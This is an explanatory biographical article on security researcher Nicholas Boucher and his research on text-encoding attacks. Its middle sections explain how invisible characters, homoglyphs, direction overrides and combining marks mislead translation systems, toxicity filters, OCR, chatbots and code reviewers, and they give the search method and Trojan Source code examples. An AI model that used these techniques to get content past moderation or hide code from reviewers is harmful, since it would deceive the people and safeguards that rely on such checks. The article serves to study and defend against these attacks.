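# Nicholas Boucher: education, Cambridge doctorate and security research

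## Education and the start of the PhD (to early 2021)

Nicholas Boucher is a computer security researcher who earned his doctorate at the University of Cambridge and works at Microsoft. His best-known papers show that text can look unchanged to a reader and still mislead software, including language models, search engines and compilers (programs that turn source code into machine instructions). His doctoral supervisor was Ross Anderson, one of the most influential figures in computer security.

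### Harvard

Boucher studied computer science at Harvard College in the class of 2019, and most of the public record of those years concerns student politics. In November 2017, while he was treasurer of the Undergraduate Council, Harvard's student government, he ran for vice president alongside Catherine Zhang, who ran for president. They won with 55 percent of first-choice votes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Zhang, Boucher Win UC Election with 55 Percent of Vote* (2017). Only 2,074 students voted, the lowest turnout in at least six years, and at times during the voting students could not reach the voting website.

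The election commission tried to repair the damage by accepting ballots by email, then left those ballots out of the count because some students might have voted twice. Berger's *After Voting Troubles, UC to Debut New Election Software* reports that at the Council's first meeting of 2018, Boucher announced that it would replace the old system, run by the university's IT department, with one from OrgSync, which already supplied software to Harvard. Evan Bonsall, a council member, objected that the old system had at least been hard to hack, and asked what would stop someone hacking the new one. Boucher replied that professionals had built it, that the university had signed a very high-budget contract for it, and that many other colleges ran student elections on it.

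The Council first used the software in that term's midterm elections. Berger wrote in *Leverett UC Slot Filled After Revote* that the commission's chair reported no complaints about it. The lack of complaints is decent evidence that students could get to the ballot, but it has little bearing on Bonsall's worry, since voters would probably not notice competent tampering.

Boucher also wrote software for the Council himself. In *Letter to the Editor*, which he sent to the Crimson after leaving office, he said he had coded an entire new website, with progress bars that let students follow the pair's campaign promises. By his count, the pair had fully completed 87.7 percent of them. Turnout in the next presidential election, in late 2018, was 35 percent higher. Boucher told Berger, in *Former Undergraduate Council Leaders Talk Tenure, Future of UC*, that students had become more engaged, largely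 because the Council communicated better. But the rise started from a low base. It implies about 2,800 voters, slightly fewer than the 2,898 of 2015, and a voting site that worked may explain part of the increase.

### Cambridge and a first post on elections

Boucher started his doctorate at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory in 2020 and kept an affiliation with Microsoft throughout. Both facts come from a list of Anderson's doctoral students in Stajano's *Rossfest Festschrift in memory of Ross Anderson* (2025). His college was Clare.

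In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, the published version of his thesis, Boucher (2024) thanks four earlier teachers in particular for leading him to this research. James Mickens joined the Harvard faculty after six years at Microsoft Research and has a following for his very funny talks on computer security, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Portrait*. Margo Seltzer is a computer scientist working on data storage and operating systems. Ron Rivest of MIT co-invented the RSA cipher and also studies voting. *Software Independence Revisited*, which he wrote with Virza, deals with elections whose results do not depend on trusting the voting software. Rakesh Khurana was Dean of Harvard College and discussed the new Council leaders' plans with them after their election, according to Berger's *UC President and Vice President Optimistic for Upcoming Year*.

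Boucher's first post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge security group, was also about voting. It appeared on 26 November 2020, three weeks after the US presidential election, in a series whose posts each review three papers. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three Paper Thursday* (2020), Boucher began by observing that schoolchildren can settle a vote in minutes by raising their hands. A large election is harder because people vote in different places at different times, and each of them needs to know that the count included their vote, that the vote stayed secret and that the total is right. These requirements conflict, since publishing every vote with a name on it would make the count easy to check but end secrecy.

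His first choice was a 2018 report by the US National Academies with 41 recommendations, most of them mundane, such as standard ballot formats, accurate voter lists, proper audits and enough money. Boucher commented that elaborate cryptography is irrelevant if the basic logistics fail. The 2017 election at Harvard had failed in this way, though he did not mention Harvard.

The second paper, a 2017 survey by Matthew Bernhard and colleagues, explains that voters must not be able to prove how they voted, because someone could then threaten or pay them and demand the proof. The survey also covers risk-limiting audits, in which officials recount a random sample of paper ballots until the result is unlikely to be wrong. Closer races need larger samples. Boucher pointed out that both the National Academies and Bernhard's group want a paper trail and advise against internet voting with current technology,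 advice that he said surprises many technologists.

He found it refreshing that the survey rejects voting on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. His reasons were that election rules are hard to enforce without an authority and that an opponent with enough computing power could control which votes count. The second problem applies to ledgers like Bitcoin's, where computing power determines who adds the next records. Election officials could avoid it by running a closed ledger, but they would then be the central authority, and it is unclear what the blockchain would add.

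The third text was the specification of ElectionGuard, a system that Microsoft was building so that voters could verify results. Josh Benaloh wrote it, and Boucher's thesis later thanked him too. ElectionGuard counts votes without decrypting any single cast ballot. The election authorities publish a key K = g^s and keep s secret. A vote m, which is 1 for a candidate or 0 against, becomes the pair (g^r, g^m · K^r), where r is a fresh random number that hides m. Multiplying two such pairs part by part gives

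(g^(r₁+r₂), g^(m₁+m₂) · K^(r₁+r₂)),

which is an encryption of m₁ + m₂. Anyone can therefore multiply all the ballots together, and the authorities decrypt only the total. Two further tools guard against cheating. Zero-knowledge proofs show that each ballot holds a permitted value, and not 1,000, without revealing which value it is. Secret sharing splits s among the authorities so that a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything.

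Voters get a tracking code to check that the final tally includes their ballot. Before casting a real ballot, they can also test the machine as often as they like by spoiling a ballot, which makes the system decrypt it on the spot.

Boucher disclosed his Microsoft affiliation in the post, which matters because he wrote that ElectionGuard addressed many of the concerns in the other two papers and named no weaknesses in it. But he recommended ElectionGuard because outsiders can check its output, whereas his 2018 case for OrgSync had asked the Council to trust the vendor's reputation and budget.

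### Ross Anderson

According to *Ross John Anderson*, Stajano's (2025) memoir for the Royal Society, Anderson took a Cambridge degree in mathematics and natural science, worked on the security of cash machines at Barclays and helped to design prepayment electricity meters for South Africa. He returned to Cambridge for a PhD at about 35. He became a lecturer there in 1995, professor of security engineering in 2003 and a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2009, and died in March 2024.

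"Security engineering" was also the title of his textbook. He used the term to mean that security is a property of a whole system, which has to withstand both accidents and attacks, and that no single technology, such as encryption, provides it. The designer has to consider how people install and run the system, what insiders can do, what users will get wrong, and who gains or loses when it fails.

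In the early 1990s, customers of British banks complained of cash machine withdrawals they had not made. The banks insisted that their systems were secure and hinted that the customers were lying. A court convicted one customer, a police constable named John Munden, of attempted fraud. Anderson, an expert witness for the defense, pressed for access to the bank's computers, and Munden won his appeal in 1996. As long as the banks could push the losses onto their customers, they had little reason to look for the fault. Anderson wrote on his website that systems break when the people who could fix them do not bear the consequences of failure. He helped found the field of security economics on that idea.

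Anderson's research group had no common project. Stajano, a former student of his, recalls that Anderson chose people with different interests, put opportunities in front of them and left it to them to take these up. Boucher is the last of the 31 people listed as having completed a doctorate with Anderson. In a one-page note for the memorial volume, Boucher wrote that Anderson taught him research, publishing and technical skills. He thought it more important that Anderson had shown by example how to set high goals, ask the important questions and redesign any system, technical or human, to make it better. He also wrote that Anderson "did not sugarcoat feedback" and that his students were stronger for it.

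The remark about feedback fits what others remember, though people write generously in memorial volumes. Jenny Blessing, another of Anderson's students, writes in Stajano's collection that he could seem gruff at first and that his digressions could be exasperating when a deadline was near. She admired the connections he made between seemingly unrelated ideas.

By the time Boucher arrived, Anderson was also working on attacks against machine learning. In 2019 he gave an invited talk on the Taboo Trap, a defense against such attacks for devices with limited energy, and he studied AI security with Ilia Shumailov, a doctoral student since 2017. Boucher's first research paper at Cambridge combined machine learning security with an older subject, how computers store text.

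### Code points, bytes and what the reader sees

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that almost all modern software follows, assigns a number called a code point to each character of nearly every writing system. Boucher reported that it then covered 143,859 characters in 154 scripts. The usual notation for a code point is "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number (base 16, with the letters A to F for ten to fifteen).

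An encoding then turns code points into bytes. The most common one, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes for each. It stores Latin a, U+0061, as the single byte 61. Cyrillic а is U+0430, or 10000110000 in binary, which is too large for one byte. UTF-8 puts the first five digits after the marker 110 and the last six after the marker 10, which gives 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal. The two letters look identical in most fonts. Characters that look the same or nearly the same are called homoglyphs.

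To display text, software decodes the bytes into code points, looks up the characters, follows the instructions of any control characters and draws the shapes that the font provides. Control characters have no shape of their own. Some set the direction of the text, which is necessary when a document mixes English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew.

| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 | On the screen |
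|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 61 | a |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | D0 B0 | а |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | E2 80 8C | nothing; keeps neighboring letters from joining |
| Right-to-left override | U+202E | E2 80 AE | nothing; reverses the order of what follows |

With the last of these, the stored digits 4321 appear on the screen as 1234. Boucher used the non-joiner to play a joke on readers of his thesis, which asks how many characters are in a string that looks like "123". The answer is 100, because 97 non-joiners follow the digits. He hid a thousand more invisible characters in the title of the same chapter.

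One displayed text can therefore correspond to many stored ones. The word "paypal" takes six bytes in Latin letters and seven with one Cyrillic а. Because p and y also have close Cyrillic lookalikes, five of the six letters have two versions each, giving 2⁵ = 32 ways to store a word that looks the same or nearly the same. Adding invisible characters makes the number unlimited. People judge a text by its shapes, while a program works on the code points. In *All posts by Nicholas Boucher*, the archive of his writing on the group's blog, Boucher calls this the "encoding-visualization gap", or visualization gap for short.

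### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers first studied them mainly in image recognition. Suppose a model f correctly labels a picture x as y, and a loss function L measures how wrong an answer is. An attacker who knows the model's internals looks for a small change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε. To find it, the attacker uses the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. If ε is small enough, a person cannot see the change.

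An attacker without access to the model's internals has to mount a black-box attack. One way is to build the example against a different model and hope it also works on the target. Another is to send the target many inputs and estimate the gradient from the labels and any confidence scores it returns.

This attack was harder to make invisible in text, because a letter can't be changed by one percent the way a pixel's brightness can. Earlier attacks on language models misspelled words or paraphrased sentences, which often shifted the meaning, and a careful reader could notice either. The visualization gap offers a way around this, because changing a code point can greatly alter the model's input while remaining invisible to the reader.

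In his simplest example, Boucher typed "paypal" into Google Translate and asked for Russian. With all Latin letters, it correctly returned "PayPal". When he replaced one "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, it returned "папа", the Russian for "dad". Translation models have a fixed vocabulary and replace any character outside it with a placeholder meaning "unknown". The software around the model may then copy the unknown word into the output or, as here, produce something else.

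## 2021 to 2023: invisible changes to text that mislead language models

Boucher's first research paper at Cambridge, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), turned mistakes like the "paypal" one into a general attack. It showed that invisible changes to text could mislead translation systems, toxicity filters and other software that processes human language. They posted the paper in June 2021 and presented it at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field. A revision in December 2021 added two more tasks, a comparison with earlier attacks and a test of a defense.

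The co-authors were Anderson, his doctoral student Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. The three had already worked together on "sponge examples", inputs that make a model run unusually slowly. Boucher states in his thesis that he did most of the work on the new paper. Shumailov devised the attack algorithm with him and helped run the experiments on a computing cluster, and Shumailov and Darija Halatova drew the illustrations. Anderson and Papernot advised, for example by commenting on methods and drafts.

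### Four kinds of change

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits the stored characters, visible or not, into words or parts of words and looks each one up in the model's vocabulary. The model then computes with the numbers it has learned for each entry. If a piece is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer breaks it into smaller pieces or marks it as unknown.

The paper used four kinds of invisible change. An invisible character inside a word can break it into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. A homoglyph, a character that looks the same or nearly the same as another, turns a common word into a rare or unknown one. A reordering uses direction characters such as the right-to-left override, so the model receives the letters in a different order from the one on the screen. A deletion adds an extra letter followed by a backspace control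 character. The display removes the letter, but the model still receives both characters.

Reorderings are especially dangerous with numbers, because rearranging the digits of an account number produces another plausible account number. In one example, the authors reversed the account number 1234 in a payment instruction, and the French translation had 4321 instead.

Deletions are the hardest to use in practice. Most programs leave out deleted text when a user copies a passage, so the attacker usually has to send the stored characters directly to the model. In later experiments, Boucher also found that most web browsers show traces of deletions.

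### Choosing the changes

The attack treats the model as a black box and searches for changes by trial and error. Each candidate is a list of numbers that encodes which changes to make and where. The search starts with 32 random candidates and scores each by how much it changes the model's output. For a translation, the score is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the original output into the new one.

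The search then tries to improve every candidate. It picks three others at random, a, b and c, and computes

a + w · (b − c),

where w is a fixed weight. It copies some of the resulting numbers into the candidate and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well. This method, called differential evolution, needs no gradients. The same search can look for a particular wrong answer, or for an input that takes the model as long as possible to process.

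The authors allowed up to five changes per text and at most ten rounds of improvement. A change meant one character for homoglyphs and invisible characters, two for a deletion and ten for a reordering, so reorderings could do more damage within the same limit.

The search took about seven minutes per sentence for translation and 18 seconds for toxicity detection. But an attacker may not need the search. Boucher reports that when he made examples by hand, his first or second random attempt tended to work, particularly against models that choose among a few labels.

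### What the attacks did

The authors tested five open-source models, published by Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and three commercial services from Google and Microsoft.

| Task | Systems | Sentences | Result with up to five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Facebook Fairseq, Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | 500 for Fairseq, 20 for each service | Quality fell as changes increased |
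| Toxicity detection | IBM classifier, Google Perspective | 250 and 50 | IBM's performance fell by up to 75% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Facebook RoBERTa | 500, or 100 when aiming for a chosen label | Chosen label in up to 80.0% of attempts |
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | BERT on Hugging Face | 500 | Chosen label in up to 90.2% |
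| Recognizing emotions | DistilBERT on Hugging Face | 500 | Chosen label in up to 79.2% |

According to Boucher and colleagues, a single change could significantly degrade a vulnerable model, and three changes could functionally break most models. However, invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or the two Hugging Face models, perhaps because their tokenizers discard such characters.

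The percentages in the table also need careful interpretation. With three possible labels, an attacker aiming at each in turn would succeed a third of the time without changing anything. In the test on names, an attack counted as a success if even one piece of the output received the chosen label, which is a lenient standard. Still, the attack on RoBERTa worked almost as well (79.6%) when the attacker saw only the model's answer, not its confidence.

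In the best-known example, a toxicity detector rated the insult "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic. After the authors added five letters, each followed by a backspace, the rating fell to 8.2%. Because this example relies on deletions, someone who posted it on a website could not count on readers seeing the sentence without the added letters.

Texts designed to mislead Google Translate also misled Microsoft's translator, and vice versa. This suggests that an attacker could prepare a text on one service and use it on another, though each test had only 20 sentences. The attacks could also slow a model down. On Facebook's translator, reorderings had the largest effect.

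Other researchers soon adopted the method. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied it to automatic fact-checkers, which search for evidence and use it to judge a claim. The changes often affected names and main verbs, which connect the evidence to the claim. An attacker who can edit the evidence could therefore stop the fact-checker from using it while leaving it readable to people.

### Defenses and their costs

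Boucher and colleagues concluded that language software needs input sanitization, which means checking or cleaning what users submit before processing it. Web developers learned this lesson when attackers typed database commands into online forms, and programs that didn't check the text ran the commands.

The simplest defense is to discard invisible characters, which rarely affect the meaning of a text. But some applications have to keep them, and multilingual documents need the characters that control text direction. Software can remove direction characters when it displays a text, or at least warn the user.

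Homoglyphs are harder to deal with. A developer can map each unusual character to its common lookalike, but Unicode is so large that a complete map would be hard to build. A simpler rule would be for the software to convert every letter of a mixed-alphabet word to the word's main alphabet, since people often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word. It should not drop the word, because an attacker could then make any word disappear. The rule also misses lookalikes within one alphabet. In 2000, for example, scammers imitated paypal.com by replacing the final l with a capital I.

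The most general defense is to draw the text as an image, apply optical character recognition (OCR) and give the result to the language model, so that its input matches what a person sees. In the authors' test on Facebook's translator, OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most attacks that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the baseline translation score by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text, and it takes extra computing time. The test favored OCR because the authors had tuned the program to the font in which they drew the text.

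### Accent marks against OCR

Two years later, Boucher and his three co-authors from the first paper, joined by Jenny Blessing, broke this defense in *When Vision Fails* (2023). They used combining marks, which are code points that add an accent to the preceding letter. Unicode has ready-made code points for common accented letters such as è, but combining marks can put almost any accent on any letter. The accent slightly changes the letter's shape, so an OCR program may misread it as a different letter.

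The authors used the same kind of search, with at most five marks per text. Their main target was IBM's toxicity classifier, applied to text read by TrOCR, a Microsoft OCR model. The share of texts it classified correctly fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to push it below 50%. Models that read images of text without a separate OCR step did no better. One that translated German into English dropped from 57.9 to 24.5 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

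The authors acknowledge that these marks, unlike the earlier changes, are visible. They argued that this hardly matters if people can still read the text, and surveyed 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They discarded six poor responses. Between 93.3% and 97.9% of the remaining participants correctly retyped the example sentences without the marks. Participants also judged whether 12 sentences were toxic. On the six that the classifier had got wrong, at least 93.8% of participants answered correctly.

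The study is good evidence that people can read short sentences with a few stray accents. It can't rule out that the accents made the sentences harder to read, because no comparison group read them without the accents. Participants might also have found the text odd, which would matter to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion.

The authors propose removing combining marks before drawing the text, which they say stops the attack completely. But the filter they printed covers 112 code points, and they count 256 combining marks in Unicode, so a real system would need a broader filter. Where the marks carry meaning, the alternative is to train the model on altered text, though the authors warn that the model might then learn to read characters that people can no longer recognize.

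### Earlier work on invisible changes

In his thesis, Boucher says that his group made the first adversarial examples for text that people cannot distinguish from the originals. This is wrong for invisible characters, because *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) described an attack that used them in April 2021, two months before *Bad Characters* appeared.

Pajola and Conti took hateful tweets, found the negative words with a sentiment tool and inserted invisible characters into them, either one in the middle of a word or one between every two letters. Of 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 11 were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". Some effects were small. A single invisible character per negative word lowered Google Perspective's median toxicity score only from 0.95 to 0.84, but Pajola and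 Conti still counted it as vulnerable.

Boucher's group added homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions, a search for the most damaging changes, and attacks that aim for a particular answer or slow the model down. Pajola and Conti could recommend a simple filter for non-printing characters, but it would let homoglyphs through, since they are ordinary letters.

Boucher leaves their paper out of his thesis's table of earlier attacks, although he thanks both men and later worked with them on search engines. *When Vision Fails* gives fairer credit, citing the two 2021 papers together as the source of the technique.

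The earlier paper *BadNL* (2020) describes a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that a secret trigger later makes the model give a chosen answer. But the triggers in its 2020 version were visible, such as an added word, a changed letter or an unusual verb tense.

Scammers used invisible characters before any of these researchers studied them. In 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin were discussing invisible characters in extortion emails, and phishers used them to hide malicious links from Microsoft's email filters. In 2021, researchers began studying these tricks as attacks on machine-learning models.

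### Whether attackers need to be invisible

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) doubted that invisibility was worth pursuing. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, they argued that security research should test attacks on real security tasks and start from what attackers want, instead of developing impractical methods. They proposed a simple attack based on rules of thumb and found it more practical than earlier ones.

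A spammer does not care if a message looks sloppy as long as people understand it and the filter lets it through. *When Vision Fails* uses accent marks on the same reasoning, because people can still understand the text even though the marks are visible.

But the criticism is weaker against *Bad Characters*. Toxicity detection is a security task, and the attacks took little skill if random changes often worked. With ten invisible changes per text, they also misled Facebook's RoBERTa about as often as five earlier attacks whose changes readers could see. Invisibility helps when the attacker has to get past a person. Someone checking a payment instruction before having it translated would notice a misspelling, but not an invisibly reversed account number.

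### Spam filters and chatbots in 2026

The 2021 and 2023 scores are for older models, and newer studies have mixed results. The threat remains for text messages. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) first checked which of Boucher's changes survive delivery to real phones. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on Android and iPhone, but reorderings did not, because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character.

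The authors then tested three messaging apps, three online spam-detection services and 11 downloadable models, and found all of them vulnerable to altered messages. Many were already poor at catching ordinary spam. The best app missed 8% of it, and one online service missed 85%.

Salman and colleagues also retrained their own models on altered spam. This protected the models well against similar alterations, but much less well against homoglyphs when the training had not included them. Combining different detectors and blocking a message if any of them flagged it worked better, but it causes more false alarms, which is a serious problem if the blocked message is a login code from a bank.

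Chatbots have become much harder to fool with simple character swaps. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting homework into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, but replacing letters with homoglyphs (lookalike characters) usually failed. The chatbots could answer one textbook question even after the researchers had changed nearly every character and people struggled to read it. The researchers think the models had memorized such questions in training and could fill in whatever was missing. If so, the models may be less robust on unfamiliar text.

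Alexander and colleagues therefore changed the questions first. One question was whether a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is always irrational. They called the numbers x and y, asked about the product of 7x and y, and replaced the 7 with a lookalike that the chatbots did not recognize. ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved the textbook version. They count this as a wrong answer and report that a few such changes were enough to produce wrong answers to all their questions. The statement is true with or without the 7, so a student who copied this proof would have lost few marks.

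## 2021 to 2023: Trojan Source and its disclosure to the software industry

In June 2021, the month "Bad Characters" appeared, Boucher and Anderson had the idea of using the same hidden characters against programmers. Their paper *Trojan Source* showed that source code can look harmless to a reviewer but compile into a different program. They announced the attack on 1 November 2021, after giving the makers of affected software 99 days to prepare, and published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2023.

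Most software projects rely on people reading each proposed change before accepting it. Reviewers once stopped an attempt to plant a backdoor in an operating system kernel because they could see that the attacker had changed == (a comparison) to = (an assignment). An invisible change would be most dangerous in a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in a component that many other programs use. The attacker would have to contribute code to the target or one of its components, or post a code sample online for programmers to copy. The hidden characters usually survive copying and pasting.

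### How the attack works

The attack combines the right-to-left override with two other direction characters. A left-to-right isolate (LRI) starts a block of text that keeps its own order but moves as a unit when the text around it changes direction. A pop directional isolate (PDI) ends the block. By nesting these blocks, an attacker can rearrange a line in almost any order.

Compilers ignore the visual effect of these characters and usually reject them if they appear among commands. But most languages allow them inside comments, which are notes for human readers, and inside strings, which are text that the program handles as data. The software that displays the code ignores where a comment or string ends, so a direction character inside one can change the order in which the rest of the line appears.

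One of the published examples is a short C program that appears to print "You are an admin." only if the user is an administrator. In C, /* opens a comment and */ closes it. The reviewer sees this line:

```
/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

The file contains the following, with abbreviations in place of the hidden characters (RLO is the override):

```
/* RLO } LRI if (isAdmin) PDI LRI begin admins only */
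```

The compiler finds the closing */ only at the end of the line, so it treats the entire line as a comment, including the test "if (isAdmin)". On the screen, the override makes everything after the opening /* run from right to left. The brace, which comes first in the file, appears at the far right, and Unicode mirrors it so that } looks like {. The test appears to the left of the brace, and the last block, "begin admins only */", appears to the left of the test. The comment therefore seems to end before the test begins. A second altered comment further down displays a fake closing brace. The compiled program contains no test, so it prints "You are an admin." for everyone.

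Boucher and Anderson call this technique commenting-out. An early return instead disguises a real command as part of a comment. In their Python example, a function appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but a hidden "return" ends the function first and the balance stays at 100. In a stretched string, text that appears to follow the string is actually inside it. Their JavaScript example appears to compare the user's access level with the word "user", but the string also contains what looks like a comment after it. The access level therefore never matches the string, and the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator.

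The attack worked in all 12 languages they tried: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Some combinations left clues that an alert reviewer might notice. In C, for example, an early return reverses the closing */ into /*. Only Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, had a partial defense, because its compiler rejected overrides but allowed isolates.

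They also tried homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike. A program can contain two functions that both appear to be called sayHello, one of them spelled with a Cyrillic Н. An attacker could use this to replace a function that processes passwords with one that also leaks them. The technique worked in ten of the languages, although the Rust compiler already warned about it and the GCC compiler for C and C++ reported an error. They tried invisible characters in function names too, but nearly all the compilers rejected them.

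### Who should fix it

The simplest defense is to forbid direction characters in source code. Programmers who need them in a program's output can write them as escape sequences, which are visible codes. A milder rule would let people still write comments in Arabic or Hebrew, provided they close every direction character within the same comment or string. An attacker could scramble the words inside a comment, but not move the mark that ends it or any code outside it.

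Boucher and Anderson want compilers to enforce such a rule by default. Their opponents think that a compiler should only compile, and that programmers should use separate tools, called linters, to check for suspicious code. Boucher replies that the main C compilers already warn about the unsafe function gets, and that a check in the compiler protects far more people.

Russ Cox, who led the development of Go at Google at the time, rejected the proposal and the fuss about the attack. In *On "Trojan Source" Attacks*, published on the day of the announcement, Cox (2021) listed similar examples from 2017 to 2020 in Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby. He added that people who accept code from strangers have worse problems, because they rarely read it carefully and a skilled attacker can hide a flaw without Unicode.

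Cox opposed a compiler fix mainly because many other programs also act on text files that contain comments or strings. Rust's developers had changed their compiler that day, but as far as he could tell they had not changed Cargo, the tool that reads a Rust project's configuration file. He thought fixing every such program would be endless work, whereas most projects use one review tool and a few editors. He wanted those tools to make suspicious characters visible.

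Cox has a good case that the attack was not new. Boucher acknowledges that after the announcement he found an earlier report to the Go project of a trick similar to stretched strings. But that report had not led to a patch, which suggests that knowing about the problem was not enough to get it fixed. Engelhardt (2021), in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks*, also told Boucher on a security mailing list that the attack was "not so novel". His objection is weaker than Cox's because he cited zero-width characters, which cannot reorder code.

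Cox also disagrees with Boucher and Anderson about how visible the attack is. He endorsed a remark that any editor that colors comments differently from code would expose the published examples. Boucher and Anderson found that the coloring varied with the editor and the attack, and expected most developers to miss it. Neither side tested this on developers.

As Cox argues, warnings in review tools cover more kinds of file, but they help only if someone looks at them. If people rarely read the code they import, a compiler check would catch some attacks that a warning on a review site would miss. Boucher recommends defenses at several points, so the two proposals are compatible.

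### The 99-day disclosure

Boucher and Anderson disclosed Trojan Source privately to the makers of affected software, giving them time to fix it before publication. They analyzed this process, known as coordinated disclosure, in *Talking Trojan* (2022). Because the flaw affected most compilers, editors and code-hosting sites, they could compare how organizations responded to the same problem.

Between 25 July and 4 August 2021 they sent a two-page summary with suggested fixes to 13 companies and open-source organizations. Five used an outside platform, HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to receive and sort reports. The platforms often replied within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless. Boucher explains that the platforms look for familiar, easily demonstrated flaws within limits set by the client, so they tend to dismiss anything new. He usually got past this by asking for a full-time employee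 of the client to review the report. When companies that handled their own reports ignored him, he contacted people he already knew there, which a researcher without such connections could not have done.

Nine of the 13 ran bug bounty programs, which pay researchers for reporting flaws privately. Five paid bounties of $525, $1,337, $1,370, $3,000 and $5,000, a total of $11,232. Two of the five had refused at first. Companies were more likely to pay than nonprofit projects, though the sample of 19 organizations is small.

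Answering questions soon became a full-time job. On 9 September the pair asked for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-backed body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers notify many organizations at once. CERT/CC accepted the case the same day, gave the recipients a shared message board and contacted more vendors. In his thesis, Boucher counts 19 organizations told in advance, including those CERT/CC added. In the conference paper, he and Anderson count 19 that they contacted themselves and three more that CERT/CC added.

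Some open-source projects were hard to contact privately. GCC, for example, advertised no confidential way to report a flaw. Boucher found that going through companies such as Red Hat worked well, because they sell open-source operating systems and employ many of the developers who write the software those systems depend on. On 18 October he and Anderson also alerted a closed mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. Flaws reported to the list can stay secret for at most 14 days, which was exactly the time left before public disclosure.

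On the same day, they obtained two CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security flaws. These are easy to get, since the issuing organization apparently does not judge whether a flaw is real, but recipients paid more attention to the reports once CVE numbers were attached. Two recipients experimented with the attack in public before the release date.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning banner and a symbol beside affected lines |
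| Bitbucket | Shows direction characters as code points |
| GitLab | Marks direction characters and suspicious homoglyphs |
| Visual Studio Code | Highlights both |
| Emacs | Highlights suspected misuse of direction characters |
| Visual Studio, Sublime Text | Ignore direction characters when displaying code |
| Rust | Compiler check, on by default |
| GCC | Compiler warning, on by default, added later |
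| LLVM (C and C++) | Check in a separate linter, not in the compiler |
| Julia | Forbids unclosed direction characters in comments and strings |
| Java | Declined; "Not a Bug" |
| Node.js (JavaScript) | Declined; recommends scanning tools |
| Python | Might address it in a future version |
| Go, C# | No commitment |

Boucher and Anderson report that nine of the organizations they contacted committed to a patch. In his thesis abstract, Boucher says the disclosure led to patches for "dozens" of leading products, but the chapter on Trojan Source names only 11, and he regards the changes to Visual Studio and Sublime Text as partial. Microsoft, where Boucher had an affiliation, protected users of Visual Studio Code but made no commitment for C#.

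Boucher thinks that divided responsibility made it easier to refuse, because language teams and editor makers can blame each other's products. Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the problem lay with review tools and that the Java team does not provide any. The Node.js developers refused because JavaScript has no separate compilation step, so a check would run only when the program does, and a false alarm could stop software already in use.

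The announcement attracted 38,888 visitors to the attack's website in two days. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the attack "really clever" in *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security. Another blog claimed in a headline that the flaw threatened "the Security of All Code", which Cox considered the worst of the exaggerated coverage.

The pair had submitted the paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where authors must stay anonymous during review. A conference chair approved the public announcement of the flaw in advance, but according to Boucher, the reviewers rejected the paper partly because the publicity had revealed who wrote it. He argues that reviewers should avoid looking up news about the papers they judge, since researchers have to publicize a flaw to get people to install the fixes.

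In January 2022 the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, proposed a working group on the problem. Boucher expects the long-term solution to come from there, but he warned that guidance from Unicode could take years to reach compilers.

### Why language models went unfixed

Boucher and his co-authors had also told the makers of the language models in "Bad Characters" about the models' flaws. More than two years later, he reported that virtually nothing had changed, except that Google Translate had apparently become robust to homoglyphs and invisible characters, though it was still vulnerable to direction characters.

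He suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent fixes than people who build operating systems, and users have different expectations of reliability. The press also paid much less attention. Within a company, the security team and the machine-learning team may each expect the other to deal with the problem.

Cost is probably not the main reason, since the paper's simplest defense was to filter the input, which needs no retraining. The difference may also come partly from how hard the researchers pushed. For Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson had CVE numbers and help from CERT/CC, and they followed up persistently for months. For the language models, the researchers "just notified contacts" at the companies and did not submit the flaws to bounty programs, because they did not expect the programs to accept them.

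### His views on publication and bounties

Boucher believes that the benefits of publishing attacks "far outweigh" the harm. He thinks publication teaches developers what to defend against, and a fixed publication date makes companies prioritize the repair. The Julia team's response supports his first point, since they had no advance notice and fixed their language after reading about the attack.

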